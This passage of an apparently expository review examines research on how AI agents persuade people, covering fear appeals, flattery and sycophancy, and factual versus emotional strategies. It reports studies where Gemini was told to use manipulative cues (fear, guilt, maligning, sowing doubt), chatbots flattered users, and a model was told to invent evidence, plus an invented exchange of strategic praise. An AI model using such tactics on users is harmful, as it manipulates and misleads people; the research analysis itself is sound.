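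*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder one, a neutral one or no message, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the frightening messages moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, which would be about 7 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points.

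Messages with a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43 SD, compared with 0.21 SD for those without one. This supports Witte's emphasis on giving people something useful to do. But messages without one still persuaded people, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. In the 21 samples with at least three levels of fear, the most frightening messages did about as well as the moderately frightening ones, so the averages show no critical point.

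Witte's model can be consistent with this. She expects people who get no advice to rely on what they already believe, and most smokers already know that quitting would help. So the audience for a message that leaves out efficacy may not feel helpless.

The 0.29 figure probably overstates what fear adds to an argument. When an experiment had several comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues chose one that received no message if possible, so some of the effect may come from receiving any message about the subject, frightening or not. A designer choosing between a calm agent and a frightening one needs to know how much more persuasive a frightening argument is than a calm one, and that difference is likely to be smaller.

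Researchers measured whether people felt afraid in only 71 of the 248 samples. A message can frighten people without persuading them much, as research on road safety shows. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, found that threatening messages greatly increased fear, with a correlation of 0.64. Yet Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated the persuasive effect of driving-safety messages at 0.11 SD, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

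### Why a policy opinion differs from a health behaviour

Only 13 of Tannenbaum's 248 samples concerned the environment or society. Their average effect was 0.24 SD, with a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.45, so the typical effect on these topics could be negligible or larger than the overall average.

The link between the action and the danger is weaker in politics than in health. Sunscreen protects the person who wears it, but nobody becomes safer by believing that the government should ban surveillance. One signature rarely changes a law either, because a petition's success depends on thousands of other people and on whoever receives it. An agent can truthfully say that signing is easy, but it will seldom have good evidence that signing will help. By Witte's account, using fear to get people to sign a petition therefore risks leaving them alarmed and helpless.

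Other differences make political persuasion easier. People can change an opinion without effort, while giving up cigarettes takes months. A signature is also a single action. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 SD for messages that recommended a single action and 0.21 SD for those recommending a repeated one. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions. The one study in the review that measured behaviour found that adding a fear appeal made no difference to tetanus vaccinations.

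In politics, both sides can claim to offer protection. Smokers rarely hear campaigns about the dangers of quitting, but people deciding whether to support police use of facial recognition hear about terrorists from its supporters and about constant surveillance from its opponents. *Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship*, a book chapter on political psychology, concludes that anxiety makes people more likely to support protective policies, and that partisanship shapes which policies those are.

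Fear may help some causes more than others. In *The Politics of Fear*, Jost and colleagues (2017) combined studies in which threat correlated with conservatism at between 0.12 and 0.31. They also found that individuals became slightly more conservative after events such as terrorist attacks. If this carries over to conversations, fear would help an agent more when it argues for police cameras than when it argues against them. An experiment on one policy would then be weak evidence about fear in general.

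### Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, counted an agent's use of fear and guilt and measured its effect on people in the same conversations. The team, which works mainly at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

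In the policy task, participants rated a national policy from 0 to 100. British participants, for example, might rate high-speed rail or tax breaks for private schools. About a third of participants then turned over six flip cards with arguments for one side. The rest talked for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which followed hidden instructions to argue for one side. Half of the Gemini agents also had instructions to use manipulative cues, which are message features that researchers count as signs of manipulation. The other half instead had instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

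Participants then rated the policy again. Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants whether they would sign an anonymous petition and whether they would donate part of a bonus (up to $3 in the United States) to a campaign group. The researchers had invented the groups and told participants this afterwards.

In the finance task, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two fictitious supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects. In both tasks, they could also consult an adviser and commit bonus money to their choice.

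The study measured whether people who began on the opposite side from the agent or the cards crossed the midpoint of the scale. It counted everyone else as having strengthened their view if they moved at least halfway from their starting rating to the end of the scale. The percentages below come from the study's counts.

| Percent of participants | Flip cards | Agent without cue instructions | Agent with cue instructions |
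|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: strengthened their view | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: strengthened their view | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: strengthened their view | 58 | 50 | 59 |

In the policy task, both agents beat the flip cards on every measure except donations, where the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. This comparison can't isolate the effect of manipulation, because the agents also answered questions, which the cards didn't do. An honest agent might have beaten the cards too.

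Akbulut and colleagues describe the agent as most effective in finance and least effective in health, but that ranking depends heavily on the cards. The health cards, which were made to look like reviews from focus groups, strengthened 58 percent of views, compared with 17 percent for the finance cards. In absolute terms, the agent with cue instructions changed more minds about supplements than about policies.

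The differences between countries are also hard to interpret. Indian participants were more likely than the others to sign or pay in the policy and health tasks, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. But the analysis pooled people who read cards with people who talked to Gemini, and the Indian policies differed from the British and American ones. The results therefore don't show that people in any one country are easier for an agent to manipulate.

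### How often a tactic appears and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity, how often an agent uses manipulative cues, from efficacy, how far it changes beliefs and behaviour. They measure propensity separately because they regard manipulation as harmful even when it fails. Their list has eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning other people or groups
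- sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user
- sowing doubt about the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

An LLM judge checked every response in the policy conversations for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of responses from agents instructed to use them and in 8.8 percent of responses from agents given only a side to argue for. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning were the most common cues.

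The instructions made no significant difference to any of the four policy outcomes, though the cues may still have had an effect. The largest gap was in changing sides, at 3.4 percentage points, and a rough calculation from the counts gives a margin of error from −2.7 to 9.5. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 3.4 points, the researchers would have needed about 3,400 people per group who began on the opposite side, but they had just over 500.

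The contrast is also less sharp than 30.3 against 8.8 percent suggests, because people heard several responses. If each conversation had five responses, each with the same independent chance of containing a cue, about 84 percent of conversations with the instructions would contain at least one cue, compared with about 37 percent without them. Real cues probably cluster in certain conversations, but many people in the group without the instructions must still have encountered one.

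The cue instructions did lead more people to strengthen their views in the finance task. In the health task, they raised both belief outcomes, with the share of people changing sides rising from 41 to 55 percent. It is unclear whether fear or guilt caused these changes, because the researchers counted cues only in the policy task, where they had validated the judge. Participants in the health task also rated the agent as more knowledgeable when it had the cue instructions (3.32 out of 5, compared with 2.78). The instructions evidently changed more than the number of cues, and may have made a stiff agent more forthcoming.

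The harm from a deployed agent depends on both how often it uses a tactic (propensity) and how well the tactic works (efficacy). A tactic that appears in 1 percent of conversations and sways one listener in ten affects as many people as a tactic that appears in 10 percent and sways one in a hundred. If researchers only counted cues, the common tactic would look ten times worse. If they ran an experiment in which every agent used the rare tactic, they would overestimate its harm in deployment.

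The cue counts are approximate. The judge agreed with expert labels 94.8 percent of the time on clear examples. It agreed with human raters 57.3 percent of the time on a harder set of borderline cases that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. People also disagreed with each other about these cases, and laypeople agreed with experts no better than chance. Because the same judge scored both groups of agents, the gap between 30.3 and 8.8 percent is more reliable than either number alone.

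### Why fear and guilt went with less persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people were more likely to change their beliefs or behavior when a particular cue appeared in their conversation. When the agent had appealed to fear or guilt, participants were less likely to change their beliefs or do what it encouraged. When it had maligned others or sown doubt about the user's environment, they were more likely to change their beliefs. The researchers corrected these results after finding a data-filtering error in the first version of their analysis.

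If fear and guilt really did reduce persuasion, Witte's model could explain why. Users might have felt threatened without seeing a remedy, or felt that the agent was trying to manipulate them. The finding would not contradict Tannenbaum's meta-analysis, because the two teams define appeals to fear differently. Akbulut and colleagues count only messages that exaggerate or invent a danger, so an accurate warning about lung cancer is a fear appeal in the meta-analysis but not a manipulative cue in the Gemini study. Listeners may accept accurate warnings but discount exaggerated ones.

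However, these are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of tests. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, although the analysis left out rare cues. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 32 tests of cues with no effect would produce one or two significant results on average. The researchers present the analysis as exploratory.

A bigger problem is that the agent chose its tactics during the conversation. It may have turned to fear after calmer arguments failed. The user's resistance would then explain both the fear appeal and the lack of persuasion. Suppose 500 users are open to the agent's argument and 500 are resistant, and fear has no effect on anyone. If the agent uses fear more often with the resistant users, fear will appear to make persuasion less likely.

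| | Open users | Resistant users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an appeal to fear | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Conversations without one | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Changed their minds after an appeal to fear | 60 | 60 | 120 (30 percent) |
| Changed their minds without one | 240 | 40 | 280 (47 percent) |

The agent persuades 60 percent of open users and 20 percent of resistant ones, with or without fear. Across all users, however, fear appears to reduce persuasion by 17 points, and its correlation with persuasion is −0.17. Even if fear had persuaded an extra 5 percent of each type, only 35 percent of users would have changed their minds after a fear appeal, compared with 47 percent without one.

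Nobody has shown that Gemini behaved this way, but its use of cues varied with the user. When a language model played the participant, the rates were 64.5 percent with cue instructions and 22.3 percent without, more than twice the rates with real participants. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants converse.

Topics could distort the correlations in a similar way. An agent has more frightening material to use when arguing about facial recognition than about high-speed rail. If people also hold firmer opinions about facial recognition, fear will appear to make the agent less persuasive even when it has no effect. Conversation length is also a problem, since longer conversations give the agent more chances to use a cue.

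The positive correlations need the same caution. A user who complains that the newspapers never report the truth invites an agent to agree, and may already partly share the agent's position. Sowing doubt could plausibly persuade people, because it can discredit the sources they would use to check the agent's argument. There is less reason to think that maligning others persuades people if it works by making them angry. *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion*, which covers 55 studies and 6,805 people, found no significant effect of anger on attitudes and only a weak one on behaviour.

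### What a randomised test would need

A better test would choose the tactic at random rather than leave the choice to the agent. Assigning each user at random to a whole emotional strategy does this, but it doesn't show which message made the difference. Researchers could let the conversation run until the agent is about to appeal to fear, have it draft a frightening reply and a calm one, and show the user one of the two at random. Resistant users might still reach this point more often, but they would be equally likely to get either reply. The test would then measure how well fear works at the moments when an agent would use it.

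The researchers would also have to randomise the opening message to find out how fear affects people who haven't yet resisted. They should analyse only the first randomised reply in each conversation, or account for the later ones, because a frightened user may steer the rest of the discussion differently. They must also keep anyone who quits after the reply in the analysis.

The two replies should contain the same facts and be about the same length. A third version could exaggerate the danger, to separate the kind of fear appeal used in the health experiments from the kind Akbulut and colleagues counted. Guilt should be tested separately, because if a message both frightens and accuses, researchers can't tell which part had the effect. Every condition should cover several policies, with agents arguing on both sides.

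To test Witte's model, half of the frightening replies and half of the calm ones would also include a sentence explaining what the user can do and why it would help. If the model is right, this sentence should make the frightening replies more persuasive by a larger margin than the calm ones. Participants would also rate how afraid they felt, how useful they thought signing would be, and whether the agent seemed manipulative. The researchers should name one main outcome in advance and correct the others for multiple testing.

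Testing whether the extra sentence adds 2 points more to the frightening reply than to the calm one would take 7,056 people across the four conditions, under the assumptions used for the Market Street experiment.

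## Flattery

Flattery is praise given to influence someone, whether or not they deserve it. Unlike appeals to fear and guilt, which make the listener uncomfortable, it usually feels pleasant. Research on chatbots tends to treat it as part of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise its user at the expense of accuracy. Experimenters have to define flattery more precisely. Suppose a player on Market Street tells the agent campaigning for AI judges, "They'd be unfair, because they'd learn from past rulings, and plenty of those were unfair." The agent could reply in any of these ways (the replies are invented).

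| What the agent offers | Reply |
|---|---|
| Deserved praise | That's a careful argument. You've explained exactly where the unfairness would come from. |
| Insincere praise | You have one of the finest legal minds I've ever come across! |
| Agreement | You're right, AI judges would be unfair. |
| Warm tone | Hello, and thanks for stopping! I'd love to hear more about that. |

A reply praising the user's careful argument would also be insincere if the agent sent it to everyone. It is hard to tell whether an LLM means what it writes, but a researcher can check whether its praise depends on the user's argument. If a weak argument gets the same compliment, the user learns nothing from it. This check doesn't settle whether such praise also wrongs the user.

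Agreeing with someone's view on a policy is different from praising them. An agent can agree curtly, or praise an argument while rejecting its conclusion. Tone can also vary independently of agreement and praise. For example, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots that all had the same instructions on tone.

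Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that skilled human flatterers create openings for praise, while chatbots mostly wait for the user to state a view and then endorse it. An agent collecting petition signatures is more like the human flatterer, because its designer gave it a goal that agreeing with the user may not serve.

### How praise could change an opinion

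Praise could make the user like the agent. *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, a Japanese paper on how computer messages affect users' moods and choices, summarises older research in which people liked those who complimented them and accepted their suggestions more readily. A shop benefits directly if customers like it. On Market Street, liking the agent would also have to make its claims more believable or make refusing feel rude. A user who felt rude refusing could sign without having changed their opinion.

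A compliment may also feel like a favour to return. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer, and that they worked longer and better for it. But that computer had given them useful help, which is a bigger favour than a compliment.

Praise might also make it easier for users to back down. Du and colleagues connect flattery to self-affirmation theory, which holds that people are motivated to protect their sense of self-worth. Admitting a mistake about politics can threaten that sense, but a user whose intelligence the agent has just praised may feel less threatened by conceding a point. A user who doesn't feel under attack may also spend less effort looking for flaws in the agent's case.

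Suspicion can prevent flattery from working in any of these ways. The Japanese paper, citing the psychologist Robert Cialdini, notes that compliments stop increasing liking and compliance when the flatterer clearly wants to be liked, and an agent asking someone to sign a petition has an obvious reason to be nice.

Praising a user's reasoning can also fail because the user believes the praise and becomes more confident in the opinion the agent wants to change. If an agent arguing for AI judges calls the case against them excellent, the user may reasonably conclude that they are a bad idea. One participant in an experiment described below thought the chatbot was agreeing with him because "I was making good points".

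### Computers and shops that flatter

The best-known experiment on flattery by computers is *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), in which 41 people did a cooperative task with a computer. According to a Japanese paper, each participant thought of an animal and answered yes-or-no questions until the computer guessed it. Participants received sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. Those in the flattery group knew that the compliments had nothing to do with how well they had done.

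Compared with people who got generic feedback, the flattered participants were in a better mood, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more favourably. They responded much like people who received sincere praise. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person.

With about 14 people in each group, however, the smallest difference the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting was slightly more than one standard deviation. Sincere praise could have been considerably more effective than flattery without the researchers noticing. They also did not test whether participants would believe a claim because a flattering computer had argued for it.

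The Japanese researchers came closer to testing influence. Sixty people played a similar guessing game with a computer that flattered them, criticised them or gave neutral messages. At the end, the computer asked them to help update its database. Flattery made players calmer but no more likely to accept the computer's suggestions or agree to its request. This study was also small, so a modest effect is still possible.

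Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied flattery whose motive was obvious. According to their Hong Kong university, HKUST (2010), participants read a leaflet in which a department store complimented their fashion sense. Some then had five seconds to answer each question about the store, while others could take as long as they liked. The hurried participants rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity much more favourably than the others did.

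Chan and Sengupta explain this with two attitudes that the reader holds at the same time. The compliment automatically produces a good feeling (the implicit attitude). The reader then corrects for the store's motive and forms a more sceptical judgement (the explicit attitude). The correction doesn't erase the good feeling, which may return once the reader stops thinking about the leaflet.

To test this, they let people choose a coupon for either the flattering store or one whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54 percent picked the flattering store, compared with 80 percent of those who chose three days later. HKUST reports elsewhere that one of the studies used 55 students. If the coupon experiment was about that size, the margin of error means the 26-point difference could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 50 points.

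If this result carries over to LLM agents, the worst moment for an agent to ask for a signature would be right after a compliment. A researcher who measured opinions only at the end of the conversation could miss an effect that appears days later. The effect of persuasion by chatbots usually fades over time instead.

In a third experiment, bad news about the store, such as high prices or a narrow range, lowered people's explicit attitudes but not their implicit ones. Flattery did not have its usual effect on people who had first written about one of their own good traits. This fits the idea that flattery satisfies a wish to feel good about oneself, since the writing had already satisfied that wish. An agent may therefore gain less from praising a confident user, or one who has just earned coins for arguing well.

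In 2018, Cavazza and Guidetti studied politicians' flattery of crowds. Unlike a chat, a political speech has bystanders. Du and colleagues note that observers can ridicule someone who flatters in public, whereas usually only the user sees a chatbot's compliments. A chatbot can therefore tell every user that their question was unusually perceptive without other users seeing the compliment.

### Sycophancy and political opinions

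In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied flattery during actual disagreement. They asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Most participants then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers instructed the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough in one group and that it had gone too far in another, and they assigned it no position in a third. They did not instruct it to persuade anyone. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their views.

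| GPT-4o's position | Effect on opinion, in points | Conversations with enthusiastic praise or validation, and conversations rated sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 94–99 percent; 87.4 percent |
| None | −0.37 | 94–99 percent; 98.2 percent |
| Too far | +0.38 | 94–99 percent; 86.9 percent |

An LLM judge rated a conversation as sycophantic if the chatbot reinforced the user's opinion and either didn't challenge it or did so too weakly to matter. These conversations changed opinions no more or less than the others, but users felt the chatbot's views were closer to their own, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive. Perceived persuasiveness was again a poor guide to attitude change.

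Frantzi and colleagues treat this as an association because they did not assign sycophancy at random. The test is also weak, since only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy. The margin of error runs from about −0.54 to 0.44 points, so the test could have missed an effect as large as the whole shift in the "too far" group. It may also have missed an effect if it pooled the groups. If praise had helped both agents persuade, it would have lowered ratings in one group and raised them in the other, and the two effects would have partly cancelled out.

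Still, sycophancy in this sense probably does little to persuade, because agreeing with an opinion doesn't change it. If a user opposes AI judges and the agent agrees, the agent has abandoned its goal. Agreement can help with people who are already on the agent's side. That may be useful to a campaign, since most of the extra signatures in the British petition experiments came from existing supporters. To win over an opponent, the agent has to offer praise without agreeing.

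Experiments that combine flattery with agreement mainly measure whether a chatbot can make people surer of what they already think. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three such experiments with 3,285 people in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o in the first experiment. The chatbot had instructions to validate their view, instructions to question it, or no special instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

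Talking with validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking with questioning chatbots made them less so. People preferred the validating chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the questioning ones highly biased.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, comes closest to separating praise from argument. Some of the validating and disagreeable chatbots gave facts supporting their side, while others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts drove the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. This suggests that flattery makes people want to keep talking to an agent, and that the information it gives them changes their minds.

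Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that even a sycophantic chatbot can move people away from their first inclination. The 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest, how much money to send to another participant and how strongly to support an economic policy. They first indicated which way they were leaning, and for about two-thirds of the decisions they then talked to a chatbot for around three minutes.

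Conlon and Schwardmann's standard chatbot flattered users in all 30 tasks and gave 63 percent more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had expected people to move further apart. When the chatbot was told to be more sycophantic, people's choices converged less, but they still didn't end up further apart than without a chatbot.

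The two sets of results are compatible. Rathje and colleagues gave their chatbots strong instructions to take a side, and Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on attitudes in Rathje's research. People can still learn from a chatbot that flatters them if it also mentions some arguments against their views. Convergence was greater when the chatbot stated more objective facts and raised a larger share of opposing arguments. Users can also discount the bias if they expect it. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than people who used it less, which may mean that practice helps.

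More flattery doesn't always make a chatbot more popular. In one study, participants found a more sycophantic version of a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard version, which was already flattering. Rathje's participants compared validation with disagreement, so they may have been choosing between too much flattery and none.

### Whether warmth or agreement does the work

A friendly tone seems to matter less than what the chatbot endorses. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 people. In one, 804 participants imagined being in a dispute in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong. Each read a reply that either took their side or didn't, written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one.

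Taking the participant's side raised their sense of being in the right by about 62 percent and reduced their willingness to apologise or make amends by about 28 percent. The style made no significant difference to either. In a separate experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot, and the effects of sycophancy were smaller but in the same direction (25 and 10 percent). Participants trusted the sycophantic replies more. These results concern people's judgement of their own behaviour, which they badly want to be right about, so sycophancy may have less effect on an opinion about AI judges.

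Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied compliments and agreement independently. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o. Half of the agents praised the user ("That's an excellent point!"), and half kept to a neutral, professional style. Within each half, some agents supported whatever position the user took, and others presented both sides throughout. Participants then rated how authentic the agent seemed.

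| Perceived authenticity, from 1 to 7 | Agreed with the user | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The agent that combined compliments with agreement seemed the least authentic. Twenty-six participants who met it expressed scepticism about it, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. Some participants who met the agent that gave compliments but presented both sides were pleased that it acknowledged their view and gave them something new to think about. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal but start to look for a motive when they receive several at once.

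The evidence for this pattern is thin, because it is only just statistically significant and participants barely noticed the compliments. They rated the praising agents 4.97 out of 7 for warmth and friendliness and the neutral ones 4.81. If the pattern is real, it could help persuaders, since it implies that disagreement makes praise more believable.

The experiment is also relevant to the idea that praise weakens counterargument. Sun and Wang measured reactance partly by asking whether people had looked for flaws in the agent's replies. Agreement lowered reactance from 2.75 to 2.09, but compliments had no significant effect on it. So people resisted less when the agent repeated their own opinion, which a persuader can't do while arguing against that opinion.

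Sun and Wang found no overall change in attitudes to self-driving cars. The agreeing agents could still have changed attitudes, because they would have pushed supporters and sceptics in opposite directions and left the average unchanged.

### Praising the user while arguing the other side

Here is how an agent might keep the praise and drop the agreement (the exchange is invented). A user opposes AI judges and writes that nobody could challenge a machine's ruling, because nobody could see how it had reached it. The agent replies:

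> You've gone straight to the right test, which is whether the losing side can see the reasons and dispute them. Human judges often fail it in small claims, where a ruling may be two lines long. This system would have to list every fact it relied on, and either side could take that list to a human judge.

The agent praises the test the user proposed, then uses it to argue for the conclusion the user rejected. This lets the user change sides without abandoning their reasoning. When the user objects that a list of facts isn't a reason, the agent calls the objection "a sharp distinction" and explains that the system would also state which rule it had applied to each fact.

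Both compliments are deserved. But if the agent also calls the third and fourth objections sharp, the user may start to wonder whether it would praise any objection. A sycophantic agent, by contrast, would have dropped its case after the first message.

To test whether the praise helps, a researcher needs a comparison message that drops the praise but still shows that the agent understood the objection, because people may respond to being understood rather than to being praised. Deleting the whole opening sentence would remove both. The comparison message should begin, "The test is whether the losing side can see the reasons and dispute them," and continue unchanged.

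No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of praise from an agent that argues against the user. In the voice study, nearly every agent that argued for a position also praised the user, which left almost no unpraised users for comparison. Sun and Wang's complimentary agents either agreed with the user or stayed balanced. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs that flattery helps people accept criticism and found none, but their more sycophantic chatbot also agreed more and gave more supporting arguments, so they did not vary praise on its own.

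The closest attempt concerns ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) randomly assigned people to an assistant that gave information for or against the system in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. A chatbot page at Syracuse University, apparently built for the same experiment, labels the two styles "low flattery" and "high flattery", and its instructions call for three to five exchanges. The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller but significant independent effect.

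Unlike most of the others, this design separates flattery from the side that the agent takes. But a persuader needs flattery to increase the effect of its own argument, whichever side it argues, and not just to have an independent effect on attitudes. If flattery made people friendlier to ranked-choice voting regardless of the assistant's side, it would have helped the assistant arguing in favour and hindered the one arguing against. The experiment also used a little-known policy, on which many people have no opinion to give up, and did not assign people to an assistant that opposed their existing view.

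A direct test would recruit people who oppose the agent's position and randomly assign them to one of three agents that use the same arguments. One would acknowledge each objection without praise, another would praise only the good objections, and the third would praise every objection equally. Detecting a 2-point difference between any two agents would take about 882 people per agent, or 2,646 in total, under the assumptions used for the Market Street experiment. The researchers should ask for ratings again after three days, in case the good feeling from praise lasts longer than the suspicion it raises. They should also ask how certain people are, because praising a user's objection may make them hold on to it more firmly.

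## Emotional and factual strategies compared

Researchers have to assign an agent's strategy at random to find out whether facts or feelings persuade better, because an agent that chooses its own tactics picks them to suit the user. Several teams have done this. Agents told to supply facts changed policy opinions more than agents that relied on stories, values or sympathetic listening, but they were no better at getting signatures.

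### Eight strategies on 707 issues

The largest comparison comes from the British survey experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. Agents given the basic prompt, which told them only to be as persuasive as they could, moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group. The table compares the other prompts with this one. The claims column gives the lowest and highest averages across four sets of conversations.

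| Strategy | What the agent had to do | Difference from the basic prompt, in points | Checkable claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Supply plenty of facts and evidence | +2.29 | 8.0–21.8 |
| Free choice | Pick from all the other strategies | +1.37 | 3.4–12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | 3.9–12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 3.3–12.0 |
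| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 1.6–4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell a sympathetic personal story | −0.02 | 2.2–6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the user's own moral values | −0.78 | 1.0–2.2 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views before arguing | −1.53 | 0.9–2.5 |

Each difference has a margin of error of about 0.45 points either way. The information prompt moved opinions by 10.6 points in total, 27 percent more than the basic prompt. Agents that could choose any strategy were less persuasive than agents told to use facts, so the models did not reliably find the best tactic by themselves.

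Political psychologists have long disagreed about how people respond to facts that challenge their views. According to theories of politically motivated reasoning, people defend their own group's views and discount facts that threaten those views, so appeals to identity, values or feelings should be more persuasive than facts. Other researchers have found that new information moves most people in the same direction by similar amounts, whatever their starting view. The British results support the latter finding, at least for text written by an LLM.

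None of the eight prompts was purely emotional. The storytelling prompt came closest, since it required "specific, emotional details" about somebody the agent had supposedly spoken to online, but it also required relevant facts. The deep canvassing prompt included instructions to validate the user's emotions, and the debate prompt allowed appeals to crisis and national greatness. Because each prompt combined emotional appeals with other tactics, these experiments can't isolate what fear or pity adds to an argument. They only show how well certain combinations work.

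Storytelling also had inconsistent results. It was 0.75 points better than the basic prompt in one set of conversations and 0.80 points worse in another, and neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero.

### More persuasion and less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive through post-training, which is any training after a model's initial learning from large amounts of text. Their best method used a reward model, a second model trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn the agent drafted at least 12 replies, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

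For Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, this raised the persuasive effect from 5.9 to 9.0 points, a gain of 51 percent, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made no measurable difference.

More persuasive agents tended to make more false claims. An LLM with web search rated the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of all claims above 50. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent with the information prompt and 78 percent with the other prompts. GPT-4.5's share also dropped with the information prompt in two experiments, from 70 to 56 percent and from 82 to 72 percent.

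Training also reduced accuracy. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open-source models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an agent with the best combination of model, prompt, training and personal data would move opinions by 15.9 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent for the average agent.

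The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When researchers told a large Llama model to make up evidence whenever a lie would work better than the truth, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary information prompt, but it was no more persuasive. The false claims may appear because an agent that has to produce 20 or more claims in a short chat runs out of facts it can recall reliably.

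### Smaller experiments on policy opinions

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, asked whether tailoring a message or discussing it makes it more persuasive. They ran two experiments with Americans, one on immigration (1,862 participants) and one on the role of teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 participants). GPT-4 always argued against the participant's opinion. It sent a general message, sent a message tailored to the participant, or held a six-turn conversation. In some conversations it argued directly. In others it conducted a motivational interview, asking questions that might lead people to their own reasons for changing their minds.

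The effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 points. Motivational interviewing often had the weakest effect, and on immigration its effect on opinions was not distinguishable from zero. The agent supplied no new information in these interviews, which makes them similar to the deep canvassing that came last in Britain. Neither method tests emotional language, but the results for both show that an agent gains little by listening if it adds no information.

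Unlike in Britain, direct conversation did no better than a single message. This may be because Argyle and colleagues' agents made much the same core arguments in both formats. If people are persuaded mainly by information, a conversation helps only when it gives them more of it. The conversations were also short, and Americans are bitterly divided on the topics discussed.

The experiments also measured how reasonable and worthy of respect people found their opponents. On immigration, participants moved towards their opponents' position without thinking any better of them. Only the conversations about education raised respect for opponents, perhaps because many of those arguments were about tolerance.

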